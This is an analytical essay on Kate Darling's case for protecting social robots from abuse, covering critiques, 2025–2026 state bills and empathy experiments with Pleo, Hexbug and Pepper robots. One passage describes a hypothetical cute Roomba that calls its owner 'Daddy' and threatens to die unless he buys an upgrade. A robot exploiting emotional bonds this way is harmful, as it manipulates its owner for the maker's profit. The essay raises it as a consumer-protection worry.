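# Kate Darling's case for legal protection of social robots

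## What Darling proposed

A social robot is a physical robot with some autonomous behaviour, designed to interact with people socially. Robotic pets are the best-known kind. In 2012 Kate Darling, a legal scholar at the MIT Media Lab, argued that societies may come to legally protect social robots from abuse, much as they already protect animals. Her argument rests on how people respond to lifelike machines, and on what cruelty to those machines might do to the people who commit it. She did not claim that the robots feel anything, and her argument does not appeal to sentience (the capacity to have experiences such as pleasure and pain) or moral status (the standing of a being that matters morally for its own sake).

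### The robots and their owners

Darling (2012) contrasted social robots with toasters in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, an article for a blog of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. A toaster makes toast, whereas Pleo, a toy dinosaur released in 2007, mimics social cues and adapts its behaviour as it learns. Her other examples were Aibo, a robotic dog that Sony developed in the 1990s, and Paro, a robotic baby seal used as a therapeutic device in nursing homes. Paro reacts to touch and speech, learns individual voices and displays what look like moods, and most patients who work with it treat it as if it were alive.

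Darling traces the difference between Paro and the toaster to anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute feelings, intentions or other lifelike qualities to things that may lack them. Even a robot that wasn't designed to be appealing can trigger it. The US military once tested a mine-clearing robot, modelled on a stick insect, that found mines by stepping on them and lost one of its six legs each time. The colonel in command stopped the exercise because he could not bear to watch the burned machine drag itself along on its last leg. He called the test "inhumane", according to the Washington Post report that Darling quotes.

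Ignorance explains some of these reactions. Small children get confused about whether a robot feels pain, and some elderly people struggle to tell a robotic companion from a live animal. But Aibo owners knew they had bought a robot dog, and some still took it out of the room before undressing or felt guilty about putting it back in its box. At MIT, students hung a curtain between themselves and Kismet, a robot with a moving face, because the face distracted them. Darling borrows the psychologist Sherry Turkle's explanation that a child comforting a doll can stop pretending at will, but does not fully choose how to respond to a robot that demands attention. Most of this evidence is anecdotal. It shows that some people react this way even when they know better, but not how many do, how strongly they react, or how long the reaction lasts after the novelty wears off.

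The paper behind the article went through several versions. The conference programme, University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012), lists it on a panel about social issues in robotics on 21 April 2012. In the abstract of that version, *Extending Legal Rights to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) asked whether projecting emotions onto objects could lead to "limited legal rights" for robotic companions. By September, "Rights" had become "Protection" in the title of her article. The paper came out in 2016 as a chapter in the book *Robot Law*, with a nearly identical abstract that refers to "limited legal protections" instead. The chapter also gained a subtitle about empathy and violent behaviour, which Darling had by then studied in a workshop with Pleos and an experiment with small Hexbug toys.

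### The argument in steps

Put in order, the case runs like this:

1. People anthropomorphise social robots, even when they know exactly how the robots work.
2. People want to protect the things they relate to.
3. Animal protection law, which forbids cruelty to animals even by their owners, has followed that wish more closely than any consistent biological standard.
4. As social robots spread, some people will ask for laws to protect them too.
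5. Lawmakers have reasons to grant the request, if the benefits outweigh the costs.

Every step of the argument up to the predicted demand describes people and their laws. (The evidence for the claim about animals is largely American feeling about horse meat and the campaign to save the whales.) Only the last step concerns what a legislature should do, and Darling is more tentative there. She calls her analysis descriptive and offers it as a basis for normative discussion by others.

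The prediction that people will want these laws does not by itself justify the recommendation to pass them, since people often want laws they should not get. Darling herself notes that many will say protection should not extend to things that cannot suffer, and that one may object in general to basing law on sentiment. She replies that parents who stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet are partly saving an expensive toy, but they also worry that the child will go on to kick the cat or another child. She connects this to Kant's argument that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane themselves. The recommendation therefore also depends on the empirical premise that conduct towards robots carries over to living things, which the first four steps do not support.

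The importance of that premise depends on one's view of what law is for. The blog post *Silicon Rights* (2012) reprints long passages of the conference version, in which Darling describes two views. On the first, law is a social contract that records what most people want, so a widespread wish to protect robots is itself a reason to protect them. On the second, law should steer behaviour for the good of society, and may need to change people's preferences instead of following them. A legislator who holds the second view has to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of protection, because public demand alone does little to justify it.

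She adds a practical reason that either sort of legislator could accept: if the law ignores something people feel strongly about, some of them will stop complying or take "justice" into their own hands. She grants, though, that refusing robots rights would hardly lead to anarchy.

For someone who thinks law records preferences, common and lasting attachment to robots is enough to justify protecting them. Someone who thinks law should shape behaviour also needs evidence that how people treat robots affects how they treat others, and that protecting robots would improve that treatment. Darling notes that some critics expect protection to do harm by eroding the distinction between real and fake, along with values worth keeping. In her 2012 article, she answers them with the toddler example and Kant's argument, but offers no data on whether cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to others.

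### Second-order rights

Darling proposes giving social robots what she calls second-order rights, which are limited immunities, such as protection from abuse, as distinct from liberties such as voting. The Daily Beast's *Should Robots Have Rights?* gives the example of a cat, who cannot vote or own her litter box but whom the law protects from abuse by anyone, including her owner. The law often grants some rights without others. Children cannot vote or sue, as *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) notes, and corporations count as legal persons for some purposes without having all the rights of a human being. The philosopher David Gunkel, in The MIT Press Reader's *2020*, cites Darling to counter what he considers the common mistake of assuming that anyone who raises robot rights must mean the full set of human rights.

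"Protection", the word in the title, is better than "immunity", which is slightly loose here. In the classification that most legal theorists take from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, an immunity prevents others from changing its holder's legal position. A ban on kicking Pleos instead puts a duty on people, and that duty need not be owed to the Pleo. The grounds for the ban are the distress of people who care about robots and the conduct of people who might hurt them. Both would remain even if Pleo were proved to have no inner life, so the argument doesn't depend on sentience.

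### What the law would have to say

A statute protecting social robots would have to define them. In the September article, Darling suggests "an embodied object with a certain degree of autonomous behavior" that is specifically designed for social interaction with humans. She defines them similarly in the 2016 chapter, as physically embodied, autonomous agents that communicate and interact with people socially.

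Darling sees two problems with this definition. It leaves out robots that people grow fond of by accident, such as the mine-clearing robot modeled on a stick insect and the military robots whose teams give them names and "purple hearts". It may also be too broad, since a talking museum guide or a cheap doll with a motor and a few phrases could arguably qualify, and few people would want a criminal statute to protect either.

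The legal scholar Kamil Mamak raises another objection in *Should violence against robots be banned?* (2022). He argues that nobody can reliably tell a robot's social role by looking at it, and a criminal ban has to let people know beforehand which robots they may not attack. He would instead protect "life-like" robots, those that look like humans or animals. A robot shaped like a stone or a loaf of bread would not be protected, however sophisticated its software. Mamak's test handles Darling's own best example, the stick insect, better than her wording does, because it looks like an animal. But his test still excludes the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner, even though Darling reports that people develop camaraderie and gratitude towards it. Appearance and social purpose are both only rough guides to people's emotional response, which the law is supposed to follow.

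Darling expects courts and legislators to settle most questions about mistreatment by analogy with animal abuse law, though some hard cases would remain, such as what counts as a robot's "death". The analogy may help less than she expects. A court can ask whether a dog suffered or went without food, but if a robot feels nothing, the court can only ask whether the act looked cruel, would have upset someone, or was the kind of act that hardens people. Wiping Pleo's memory might destroy everything its owner valued without looking cruel. When engineers at Boston Dynamics kicked and shoved their robots on video, people were upset enough to ask the animal rights organisation PETA to step in, so a law based on appearances could plausibly treat the engineers' acts as abuse.

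The Boston Dynamics case also helps illustrate a drawback that Darling mentions only in general terms, the risk to research and development. She also notes that the state would have to pay to write and enforce the law, and that owners would lose some control of their property. Legal protection might raise the value of social robots and speed their spread, or it might distort prices and discourage companies from making them. She doesn't quantify any of these effects, and in 2012 there was hardly a market to take figures from.

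### One Pleo, smashed in three places

Property law already gives robots some protection, but not from their owners. A man who smashes his neighbour's Pleo violates the neighbour's property rights, but he violates no one's if he buys his own and smashes it, whether in the town square or in his kitchen.

| | Property law now | Darling's proposal | Mamak's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The neighbour's Pleo | Forbidden | Forbidden, also as mistreatment | Left to property law, unless he does it in public |
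| His own, in the square | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| His own, in the kitchen | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

Destroying a neighbour's robot is already a crime almost everywhere, because it is someone else's property. But property law protects the owner's interest, so there is no offence if the neighbour consents, and a beating that leaves no damage may not count as one. A cruelty law would cover both cases.

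Property law does not stop an owner from damaging his own Pleo. The Daily Beast compares this to people filming themselves smashing iPads, which is wasteful but their own business. Darling's proposal would take that freedom away. Her model is animal protection law, which binds owners even in their own homes, and she acknowledges that protecting social robots would limit property rights.

Mamak would ban violence against robots only in public. He compares it with public nudity, swearing and drinking in the street, which Polish law punishes as minor offences because they offend onlookers, but allows at home. His draft reads: "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." The punishment would be a reprimand or a fine, with no criminal record, and accidental or artistic violence would be exempt. As evidence that such violence offends people, he cites the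 reaction on Twitter when vandals in the United States destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that had already crossed several other countries safely. He also cites a survey in which online respondents mostly opposed rights for robots and AI but supported protecting them from cruelty.

The two justifications lead to different conclusions about violence in private. Smashing a robot alone in a kitchen harms nobody if the aim is to spare witnesses. But if the aim is to keep people from becoming cruel, it matters as much as doing so in a public square, and perhaps more, since nobody is there to object. The Pleo "torture" videos that circulated soon after the toy's release complicate the distinction between private and public violence. They upset many viewers, and Darling uses them as evidence of public feeling. Yet Mamak's ban covers only violence in physical public places, so it would not have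 applied to anyone who filmed at home and posted the result online.

### Property, slaves and corporate shields

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wants robots to remain only property, and her slogan is that "robots should be slaves". According to The Daily Beast, she objects that rights would put robots on an equal footing with humans, when robots exist to extend human abilities and serve human goals. Taken literally, this objection does not apply to Darling's proposal, which does not ask for equal footing, just as a ban on beating cats has not made cats the equals of their owners.

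The worry is stronger as a prediction about where a modest law might lead. Mamak concedes that even his small public-order offence could change public morality by leading people who obey it to believe that robots matter in themselves, and that opponents of moral status for robots could hold this against his proposal. In 2012 Gizmodo's *Should we extend legal rights to social robots?* described much the same progression that Bryson expects, but found it attractive. It imagined legislators gradually extending rights to machines before any machine could feel pain.

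Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) raise a different objection in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*. They deny that machines are the kind of thing that can be granted or refused rights, but their legal argument concerns companies. They argue that the best precedent for robot rights is corporate rights, which have strengthened capital against workers, consumers and voters. They call robot rights a "smoke screen" for the harm that current AI and robotics do, and warn that powerful firms will escape responsibility once they can program their products to claim a right against state interference.

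Writers on legal personhood for AI share this concern. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes injured people suing "assetless AI defendants" while the companies that profit avoid liability, though it says mandatory insurance or human oversight could reduce the problem. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly describes people hiding behind "synthetic fronts".

This mostly does not apply to a rule that only restricts how people treat robots. The shield works only if the robot can take on liability in its maker's place or assert a right of its own against a regulator, and a cruelty ban gives it neither power. If a Paro injured a patient, the patient could still sue the manufacturer, and the state could still order every Paro off the market. Similarly, a law against kicking dogs does not protect anyone from a claim over a dog bite.

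Birhane and colleagues' comparison with guns is harder to dismiss. They note that American gun owners are often intensely attached to their weapons, and they argue that the Supreme Court has put gun owners' rights above public safety. If they are right, people's attachment to an object has shaped the law in the way Darling describes, with bad results.

A company could also profit from a cruelty ban even if its robots had no rights. In 2019 a drunk person in California knocked down and repeatedly kicked K5, a security robot made by Knightscope. If the criminal law gave extra protection to robots that had a face and whimpered, the makers of patrol robots would have a reason to add both features, and a protester who tipped one over would face a cruelty charge as well as having to pay for the damage. Darling had already listed commercial exploitation of people's emotional bonds among the drawbacks.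 Exceptions for security robots or acts of protest might address the problem, but they would make the definition even more complicated.

### Laws and bills up to 2026

No American state appears to have taken up a bill in 2025 or 2026 that forbids cruelty to robots. State bills on physical robots have instead sought to protect people from the robots. The law firm Mintz (2026) considers a Massachusetts bill on armed robots the most advanced of its kind in the country.

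States have been far more active on legal personhood, which they have moved to deny to AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states with laws or bills declaring that AI cannot have personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in five other states that June. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate* reports that the Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. His position is similar to Bryson's.

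Laws such as the one proposed in Ohio have little to do with Darling's proposal. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI broadly enough to include a Pleo or an Aibo. It declares all such systems "nonsentient", denies them personhood, and bars them from marrying, holding company office or owning property. It holds owners and users responsible for the harm their systems cause, and developers and manufacturers responsible for defects, which is close to what Birhane and colleagues want. It does not address how people may treat a robot. Darling also assumes that robots are not sentient, and a cruelty offence would not make a robot a person, just as it does not make a dog one. Ohio could therefore pass both this bill and a ban on smashing Pleos without contradicting itself.

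## Experiments on empathy for robots

Darling's argument starts from the claim that people react to lifelike machines even when they know how the machines work. In 2012 the evidence for this claim was mostly anecdotal. Over the next three years she tested it, first in a conference workshop with Pleos and then in an experiment with a much plainer toy.

### The Pleo workshop

Darling had already noticed the reaction in herself. Her own Pleo had a tilt sensor, and when a friend held it up by the tail, it squirmed and whimpered until she asked him to put it down. She then petted it, although she knew exactly what its makers had programmed it to do. *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (Darling, 2021), from her book *The New Breed*, tells this story and gives her fullest account of the workshop that followed.

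Darling ran the experiment in February 2013 with Hannes Gassert, one of the organisers of the Lift conference in Geneva. About 30 people, roughly 25 to 40 years old, split into five groups, each with a Pleo robot. They named the robots, petted them, and dressed them in pipe cleaners and paper for a fashion show. After about 45 minutes, Darling and Gassert had the groups tie their Pleos to the table legs and sent everyone out for coffee. When the participants returned, Darling and Gassert told them that the robots had tried to escape and needed corporal punishment. Some participants tapped their Pleo softly on the back. One picked up her group's robot and held it in her arms, and another took out the batteries, explaining a little sheepishly that this would spare it the pain.

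Then the organisers uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. They had expected at least a few people to strike the robots without hesitation, and had planned to see whether more would refuse as the violence increased. But everyone refused from the start, so they improvised. They told the participants that a group could save its own Pleo by hitting another group's with a hammer. One woman agreed, but she stopped mid-swing, petted the robot, got ready to try again and gave up. Finally Darling and Gassert threatened to destroy all the robots unless somebody struck one with the hatchet. A man volunteered his own group's Pleo and struck it on the neck until it stopped moving.

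Accounts of the event differ in their details. Two months afterward, Improbable Research's *Abusing robots* (2013) quoted Darling as saying that there were four groups, that they had spent an hour and a half with the robots, and that the victim's name was Ralf. Fisher's *Is It OK to Torture or Murder a Robot?* reported an hour of play, and Darling also recalled "about an hour" in her TED talk *Why we have an emotional connection to robots*. Zuckerman's *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, his notes on a talk she gave in November 2013, mentions six robots and a room of legal scholars. The times may differ only because the longest includes the refusals, but the number of groups is harder to reconcile.

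The accounts agree more closely on the outcome. Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) reported within weeks that only one Pleo was "killed", and MPR News' *What your interactions with robots say about your character* (2017) likewise reports that nobody attacked a robot until the final threat. In *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, a 2015 interview with Darling, Lalji writes that "most people hesitated", which understates their reluctance. Darling's statement in the TED talk that nobody would "so much as strike" the robots slightly overstates it, given the soft taps.

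She also calls the participants "unsuspecting". But according to the workshop description, which appears in IEET's *Harming and Protecting Robots* (2014), the session would explore "the psychology of hurting and killing robots designed to bond with humans". Anyone who had read it knew roughly what to expect, and may have chosen the session because the subject already bothered them.

The bigger problem is that the workshop had nothing to compare the Pleos with. People may have refused to hit the robots because they whimpered, because they had just named and dressed them, because it seemed a waste of a good toy, or because 30 strangers were watching. Some were plainly playing along, since they giggled at their own protests. People in one room also don't respond independently, since it is harder to hit a robot after others have objected. Darling herself says the workshop "wasn't science".

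At the talk Zuckerman describes, Andy Sellars of the Digital Media Law Project asked whether Darling could have done the same with stuffed animals. She answered that Turkle had found that children distinguish between robots and stuffed animals. That may be true of children, but it doesn't show whether adults would take a hatchet to a teddy bear they had spent an hour dressing up.

The radio show Radiolab had tried a rough comparison of this kind in 2011. It asked six children, aged about seven or eight, to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby upside down for as long as they felt comfortable. A Furby is a furry talking toy that says "Me scared" when someone turns it over. The children put the hamster down after eight seconds on average and the Furby after about a minute, but held the Barbie for about five minutes, until their arms got tired. Darling would predict this order, but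 six children are a small sample.

### The Hexbug study

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, fixed several of the workshop's faults. They tested people individually, followed a script and assigned participants to conditions at random. They also replaced the Pleo, a robotic baby dinosaur, with a Hexbug Nano, a small, less endearing toy that scuttles like an insect.

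The 101 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, knew the study was about robots but not that they would be asked to hit one. Each watched a Hexbug, a robotic toy, run around or lie still in a small enclosure. Some then read a short story about it. The experimenter moved the toy onto a board, where a hidden magnet held it in place, then put a mallet in the participant's dominant hand and told them to hit the toy.

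One of the two stories introduced the toy as Frank, who was friendly, got distracted easily, liked red and had recently played with some other bugs. The experimenter then told the participant to strike "Frank". The other story referred to the toy only as "this object", which had been around the lab for a few months, had got out of the building the week before and had been "behaving oddly ever since". A third of the participants read no story, and half of each group saw a moving toy, so the design had six conditions of 16 to 18 people.

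The researchers measured hesitation as the number of seconds between the end of the instruction and the blow. They scored a refusal as one second longer than the longest time they had measured. The exact score did not affect their statistical tests, which used only the rank order of the times. It does affect the averages, and the researchers do not report how many people refused.

People hesitated for 3.53 seconds on average without a story, 5.44 seconds after reading about Frank and 6.06 seconds after the story of past experience. Movement, which the researchers had expected to matter, had no significant effect (4.84 seconds for moving toys and 5.13 for still ones). The stories made most of their difference when the toy lay still:

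| | No story | Either story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still Hexbug | 2.58 s | 6.45 s |
| Moving Hexbug | 4.44 s | 5.05 s |

Darling and her colleagues offer two guesses about why. Some participants disliked cockroaches, so the toy's scuttling may have made them more eager to hit it. Or the stories may have raised expectations that the Hexbug's very simple movements didn't meet.

After the test, participants filled in three parts of a standard questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. These measured empathic concern (a person's general tendency to feel compassion for others), the tendency to identify with fictional characters, and how distressed people get when they witness others' misfortunes. The half who scored higher on empathic concern hesitated for 6.39 seconds, against 3.55 for the other half. Scores on the other two parts made no significant difference to hesitation.

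This matters because earlier experiments could not distinguish pity for a robot from reluctance to break something valuable. If people hesitated only because the robot looked expensive or clever, compassionate people would have no obvious reason to hesitate longer than others. Among participants who saw a motionless Hexbug, empathic concern was associated with longer hesitation when the robot had a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not when it had none (−0.12). Reluctance to break something valuable remains a possible explanation, since compassionate people might also be more reluctant to damage a laboratory's property. Participants also answered the questionnaire last, so those who had just hesitated to hit the robot might have described themselves as more compassionate. The researchers assume that empathic concern is too stable a trait to shift in this way.

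Popular retellings tend to focus on Frank, as Darling did when she told Lalji that high-empathy people didn't care much about the object until it "was named Frank and had a backstory". She then suggested that armies should describe their robots without personifying them, so that soldiers would not risk their lives for them. But the story without a name worked at least as well as Frank's. If that result holds, dropping the names may not help much, because a soldier who has worked beside a bomb-disposal robot for months already knows its history. In the same interview, Darling called movement "the big driver" of people's emotional responses, but her own data did not support that claim.

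The story effects are also statistically fragile. Their p-values were about 0.045 and 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and came from one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them, to about 0.09. The comparison for still toys is much stronger (p below 0.004, and still significant after correction for four comparisons), but it came from a post-hoc analysis that pooled the two stories. No group read something dull, such as a note about the toy's battery, so some of the extra delay may come from having just read an odd text. The experiment, which Darling called "just a little study" in her TED talk, measured pauses of a few seconds in people who mostly had some connection to a university.

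### What hesitation measures

Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people what they were thinking in those seconds. At the University of Glasgow, 65 people spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, which performed some tai chi and helped them write a shopping list. The experimenter then handed them a metal mallet and told them to hit Pepper hard on the head once, but stopped them when they stood up to do it.

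Only three people refused, and 44 got up without protest. In interviews afterwards, 25 mentioned the cost of the robot and 30 said they had needed time to take in the task. Eighteen had been thinking about the mallet, which some had expected to be plastic, and seven had been working out how to do the most damage. Empathy also came up, with 16 people feeling some connection to Pepper and 33 describing it as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain.

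So a long pause is not enough to show that a participant pitied the robot. Darling's participants probably worried less about the price of the Hexbug, a toy cheap enough that they got one to take home, but confusion could have slowed them just as much. Participants who obeyed were not necessarily indifferent either. Of the Glasgow participants, 37 said they had not wanted to hit Pepper and agreed only because they thought the experiment required it.

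The computer scientist Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues got even more obedience when they repeated one of Stanley Milgram's experiments with a robot as the victim. In Milgram's version, people thought they were giving a stranger electric shocks. According to *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, every participant in the robot version went up to the maximum voltage. Compared with these results, the unanimous refusal in Geneva looks like a product of its setting, because the Lift participants could protest together and didn't have to worry about spoiling an experiment.

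### Other mistreated robots

In 2007 Bartneck's group asked people to strike a robot they had just interacted with, and people hit it fewer times if it had behaved intelligently. They may have held back because a clever robot also looks more expensive, an ambiguity the later Hexbug study tried to remove. In 2009 Laurel Riek and her colleagues showed people videos of humans mistreating various robots and asked which robot they would save in an earthquake. Participants preferred the humanoid robots to the mechanical ones.

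In 2013 Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues filmed someone choking and hitting a Pleo, much as in the "torture" clips that circulated online after the toy's release. Viewers became physically agitated and reported negative feelings. The researchers then scanned the brains of 14 people while they watched similar videos of a robot and a human. Affection towards either produced similar responses, but Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reports that abuse of the human caused more concern.

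More recent experiments at Radboud University in the Netherlands come closest to the comparison the Pleo workshop lacked. Marieke Wieringa had people choose between doing a boring task and shaking a robot. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds. The robot was otherwise the same, so the sounds must have made the difference, whether people felt pity or just found the noise unpleasant.

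### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the Hexbug study with a larger sample. The closest recent test of its finding about stories is *Empathy in Child-Robot Interaction* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 73 children aged 7 to 15, which compared a sad story about a robot with a neutral one. Neither the type of story nor the children's general level of empathy significantly affected their empathy for the robot. This casts some doubt on the Hexbug results but does not refute them, because Darling's team tested adults and compared a story with no story.

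Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed 201 people one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot. In the others, people kicked and shoved a two-legged robot or a humanoid. Average anger was 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. The researchers attribute the difference to the robots' human likeness, but the abuse differed too. Several viewers thought the person tearing off the spider's legs one by one was testing its durability, while people laughing as they kick a robot over are hard to see as anything but bullies.

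Brain imaging has not made things much clearer. In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) showed 39 students photos of human and robot faces, some pierced by a needle. Prefrontal activity did not differ significantly between human and robot pain. It also did not differ significantly between faces with and without the needle, so the method may have missed the response. The students did rate the human faces as being in more pain than the robot faces.

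In that study, personal distress was the only empathy scale that correlated with brain activity. The scale that correlated with participants' responses was empathic concern in the Hexbug study and the fantasy scale in Rosenthal-von der Pütten's video study. Darling and her colleagues suggest that people may respond differently to a robot in the room than to one on a screen, which could explain part of the difference. But when researchers test several scales and a different one correlates each time, chance is a serious possibility. The evidence that many people feel bad when they see someone hurt a lifelike robot is fairly good, because it comes from different robots and methods. The evidence that compassionate people feel this more strongly, or that a story strengthens the feeling, still rests largely on the Hexbug study, which had 101 participants.

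Feeling bad for a robot also doesn't necessarily make people want a law to protect it. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, analysed written answers from what appear to be the same 201 viewers. Those who had seen the spider robot mostly rejected any special protection, and some pointed out that property law already covered it. About 40% of the more traditionally minded viewers of the two more humanlike robots supported some form of protection. More progressive viewers of those robots were often angry at the abuse, but tended to support a law only under certain conditions, such as robots becoming sentient or joining households as family members.

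The Lift participants had reacted in much the same way. Minutes after their moment of silence for the broken Pleo, Darling and Gassert asked them whether the law should protect robots from abuse, and most said that would be ridiculous. Their response reminded Darling of the early animal rights movement in the West, when people agreed that cruelty to animals felt wrong but thought legal rules would go too far.

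## The comparison with animals

Darling expects people to come to accept laws against robot abuse, much as they came to accept laws against animal cruelty. In her view, legislators have mostly protected the animals that people feel close to, so they may one day protect robots for the same reason.

### Horses, whales and kittens

Philosophers who defend animal rights usually start from sentience or pain. In her 2012 article, Darling argued that actual laws treat these as secondary. Her first example is that many Americans strongly object to killing horses for meat, and the United States has passed bans on it because of that feeling. Yet Americans eat cows, and no biological difference justifies the different treatment. Her second example is that early campaigns to save whales interested very few people, but support rose dramatically once the public heard recordings of whale songs. The songs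 made whales easier to relate to, though whales had been able to suffer just as much before anyone recorded them.

She also asks why people hate to see someone hold a kitten by the tail. They may be thinking of the kitten's pain, or they may just find it uncomfortable to watch a reaction they associate with suffering, which a Pleo also produces. In a later talk she added that people protect animals partly because they bond with them. According to Zuckerman's notes on the talk, which Smithsonian Magazine quotes, she thinks people experience an attack on an animal as an attack on whoever loves it.

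If a society protects certain animals because people are attached to them, regardless of the animals' capacities, it may someday want to protect social robots for the same reason.

The problem with the comparison is that horses and cows can both suffer. Attachment may explain why Americans protect the horse and not the cow, without explaining why they protect any animal from cruelty. The capacity to suffer could be a requirement for protection, with attachment deciding which of the animals that meet it are protected. In that case the history of animal law gives no reason to expect a law for robots, which can't suffer. Darling would need an example of a cruelty law for something that people believed felt nothing, and neither horses nor whales provide one. The whale example is also weaker because whalers had hunted several species close to extinction, which gave campaigners a reason to stop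 whaling that was unrelated to songs or pain.

Even if the animal cases supported Darling's prediction, they would do little to justify a law. A legislator who finds it arbitrary to spare horses but eat cows has no reason to repeat the mistake with robots. The history is at best evidence of what legislatures will do under pressure from people who care. The justification for a law depends on its benefits to people, which the comparison with animals cannot establish.

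### The New Breed

In *The New Breed* (2021), Darling extends the comparison well beyond cruelty. Her main argument is that animals are a better model for robots than humans are. She says that comparing robots to people leads to a "false determinism", in which everyone assumes that machines will inevitably take human jobs and replace human friends, and so overlooks the choices that companies and governments are making. Like robots, animals sense, make decisions, act on the world and learn. They also perceive the world differently from people, and people have used them for millennia to do things humans couldn't do alone. Darling is clear that animals and robots are not the same, since animals can feel and "robots suffer no differently than a kitchen blender".

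Darling points to working animals such as oxen that pulled ploughs, pigeons that carried messages and dolphins trained by the military to find underwater mines. Nobody judged these animals by how well they imitated a person, and she wants engineers to think about robots the same way. In *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, she told the philosopher Evan Selinger (2021) that it is a "total fallacy" to think robots must be humanoid because the world is built for humans.

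On responsibility, Darling cites ancient clay tablets with rules for when someone's ox wanders into the street and causes harm. Medieval Europeans sometimes put the animal on trial instead. ZDNet's *The New Breed book review* mentions a case against weevils that lasted 41 years and the trial of an elephant in Tennessee as late as 1916. Darling considers it just as absurd to blame a runaway robot as to blame a tiger that escaped because of a careless zookeeper. Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge (2023), in a review essay that shares the book's title, list her suggested measures, including licences for owners or operators, mandatory training and disclosure of risks. Most of these duties would fall on owners and producers, which puts her much closer to Birhane and colleagues on this point than their attack on robot rights would suggest.

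Darling recalls that when dogs became part of the American family, some psychologists worried that people would lose their capacity for warm relationships with each other. They were wrong, she told Selinger, because new relationships don't have to diminish old ones. She is more worried about the companies that make the robots. Selinger gave her an example from the privacy scholar Woodrow Hartzog, who imagines that his family replaces Rocco, their Roomba, with a cuter model that one day sputters, calls him "Daddy" and says it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. Darling called this concern urgent and wanted consumer protection law to deal with it before designers learn to make such robots compelling.

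The comparison with animals is weakest on the question of design. Ings (2021), in *The best books of 2021*, notes that Darling herself reminds readers that people design robots, unlike animals, and could use them to exploit our better nature. Breeders have shaped dogs to appeal to us, but they cannot change a dog's behavior overnight, as a company could by updating a robot to ask its owner for money.

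The last part of the book covers violence, empathy and rights. According to Grommé and colleagues, Darling calls the debate over whether robots have inherent rights the "wrong conversation". Based on how people have treated animals in the past, she expects a patchwork of laws, institutions and cultural norms to grow out of people's rather self-centred empathy rather than a consistent moral philosophy. She made the same prediction in 2012, with less historical support.

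Some of that history complicates the earlier claim that law follows attachment. Darling told Selinger that activists in the 1800s found plenty of people who thought some animals deserved empathy, but couldn't persuade society to protect those animals by law. So they argued that people who are cruel to animals will be cruel to people too. They had no evidence for this, and it caught on partly through class prejudice, since respectable people liked to think that the lower classes beat their animals and were a danger to everyone else. If Darling is right, sympathy wasn't enough, and the laws came only after campaigners persuaded people that they were in danger themselves. Campaigners for robots might then need a similar argument, whether or not it is true.

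### How reviewers received the book

Most reviewers liked *The New Breed*. Robinson (2021), in a short notice in Nature, called it "original, humane". Marinetto (2021), in Times Higher Education, preferred the animal analogy to the usual comparison with humans and thought it should calm fears that robots will replace people. He described the final third, on robot welfare, as a "curious but important turn".

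The less favourable reviews are brief. Publishers Weekly called *The New Breed* "upbeat if inconsistent", and the abstract of a review by the philosopher Beba Cibralic (2022) describes the book's arguments as "not always persuasive" but "worth debating". Kirkus Reviews (2021) complained that Darling gives only "cursory attention to the problem of abuse", saying that machines might suffer hardship at human hands as animals do. The complaint is odd because the book has a chapter called "Don't Kick the Robot". It also assumes that robots can suffer hardship, which Darling denies.

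Grommé and colleagues are sympathetic, but they raise a more serious problem. People have often treated animals badly, so they ask whether an approach based on that history will have good results. They also observe that Darling mostly uses examples from other cultures to show how similarly people treat animals, and they want more attention to the differences. One of her examples is Japan, where people mourn robotic dogs as well as real ones. She connects this with Shinto, in which objects can have a spirit. If attachment to robots depends on beliefs like these, the demand for protection may be strong in some countries and negligible in others, and Americans' feelings about horses would not reliably predict it.

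### The objection from suffering

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, reject the analogy for three purposes: deciding the moral status of humanoid robots, assigning legal liability, and working out how people's treatment of such robots affects their treatment of each other. They accept that robots and animals have things in common, which a summary from the University of Bergen lists as their otherness, people's ability to train them and become attached to them, and their potential to help or harm. But robots are machines rather than living, sentient organisms, so unlike animals, they do not suffer.

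Darling accepts this argument as a claim about moral status, and she never said that anyone owes Pleo anything. But the argument weakens the case for a law, because the best reason for cruelty laws doesn't apply to robots. A ban on beating dogs prevents a great deal of pain even if it never improves anybody's character, whereas a ban on beating Pleos prevents no pain and so has to be justified entirely by its benefits to people.

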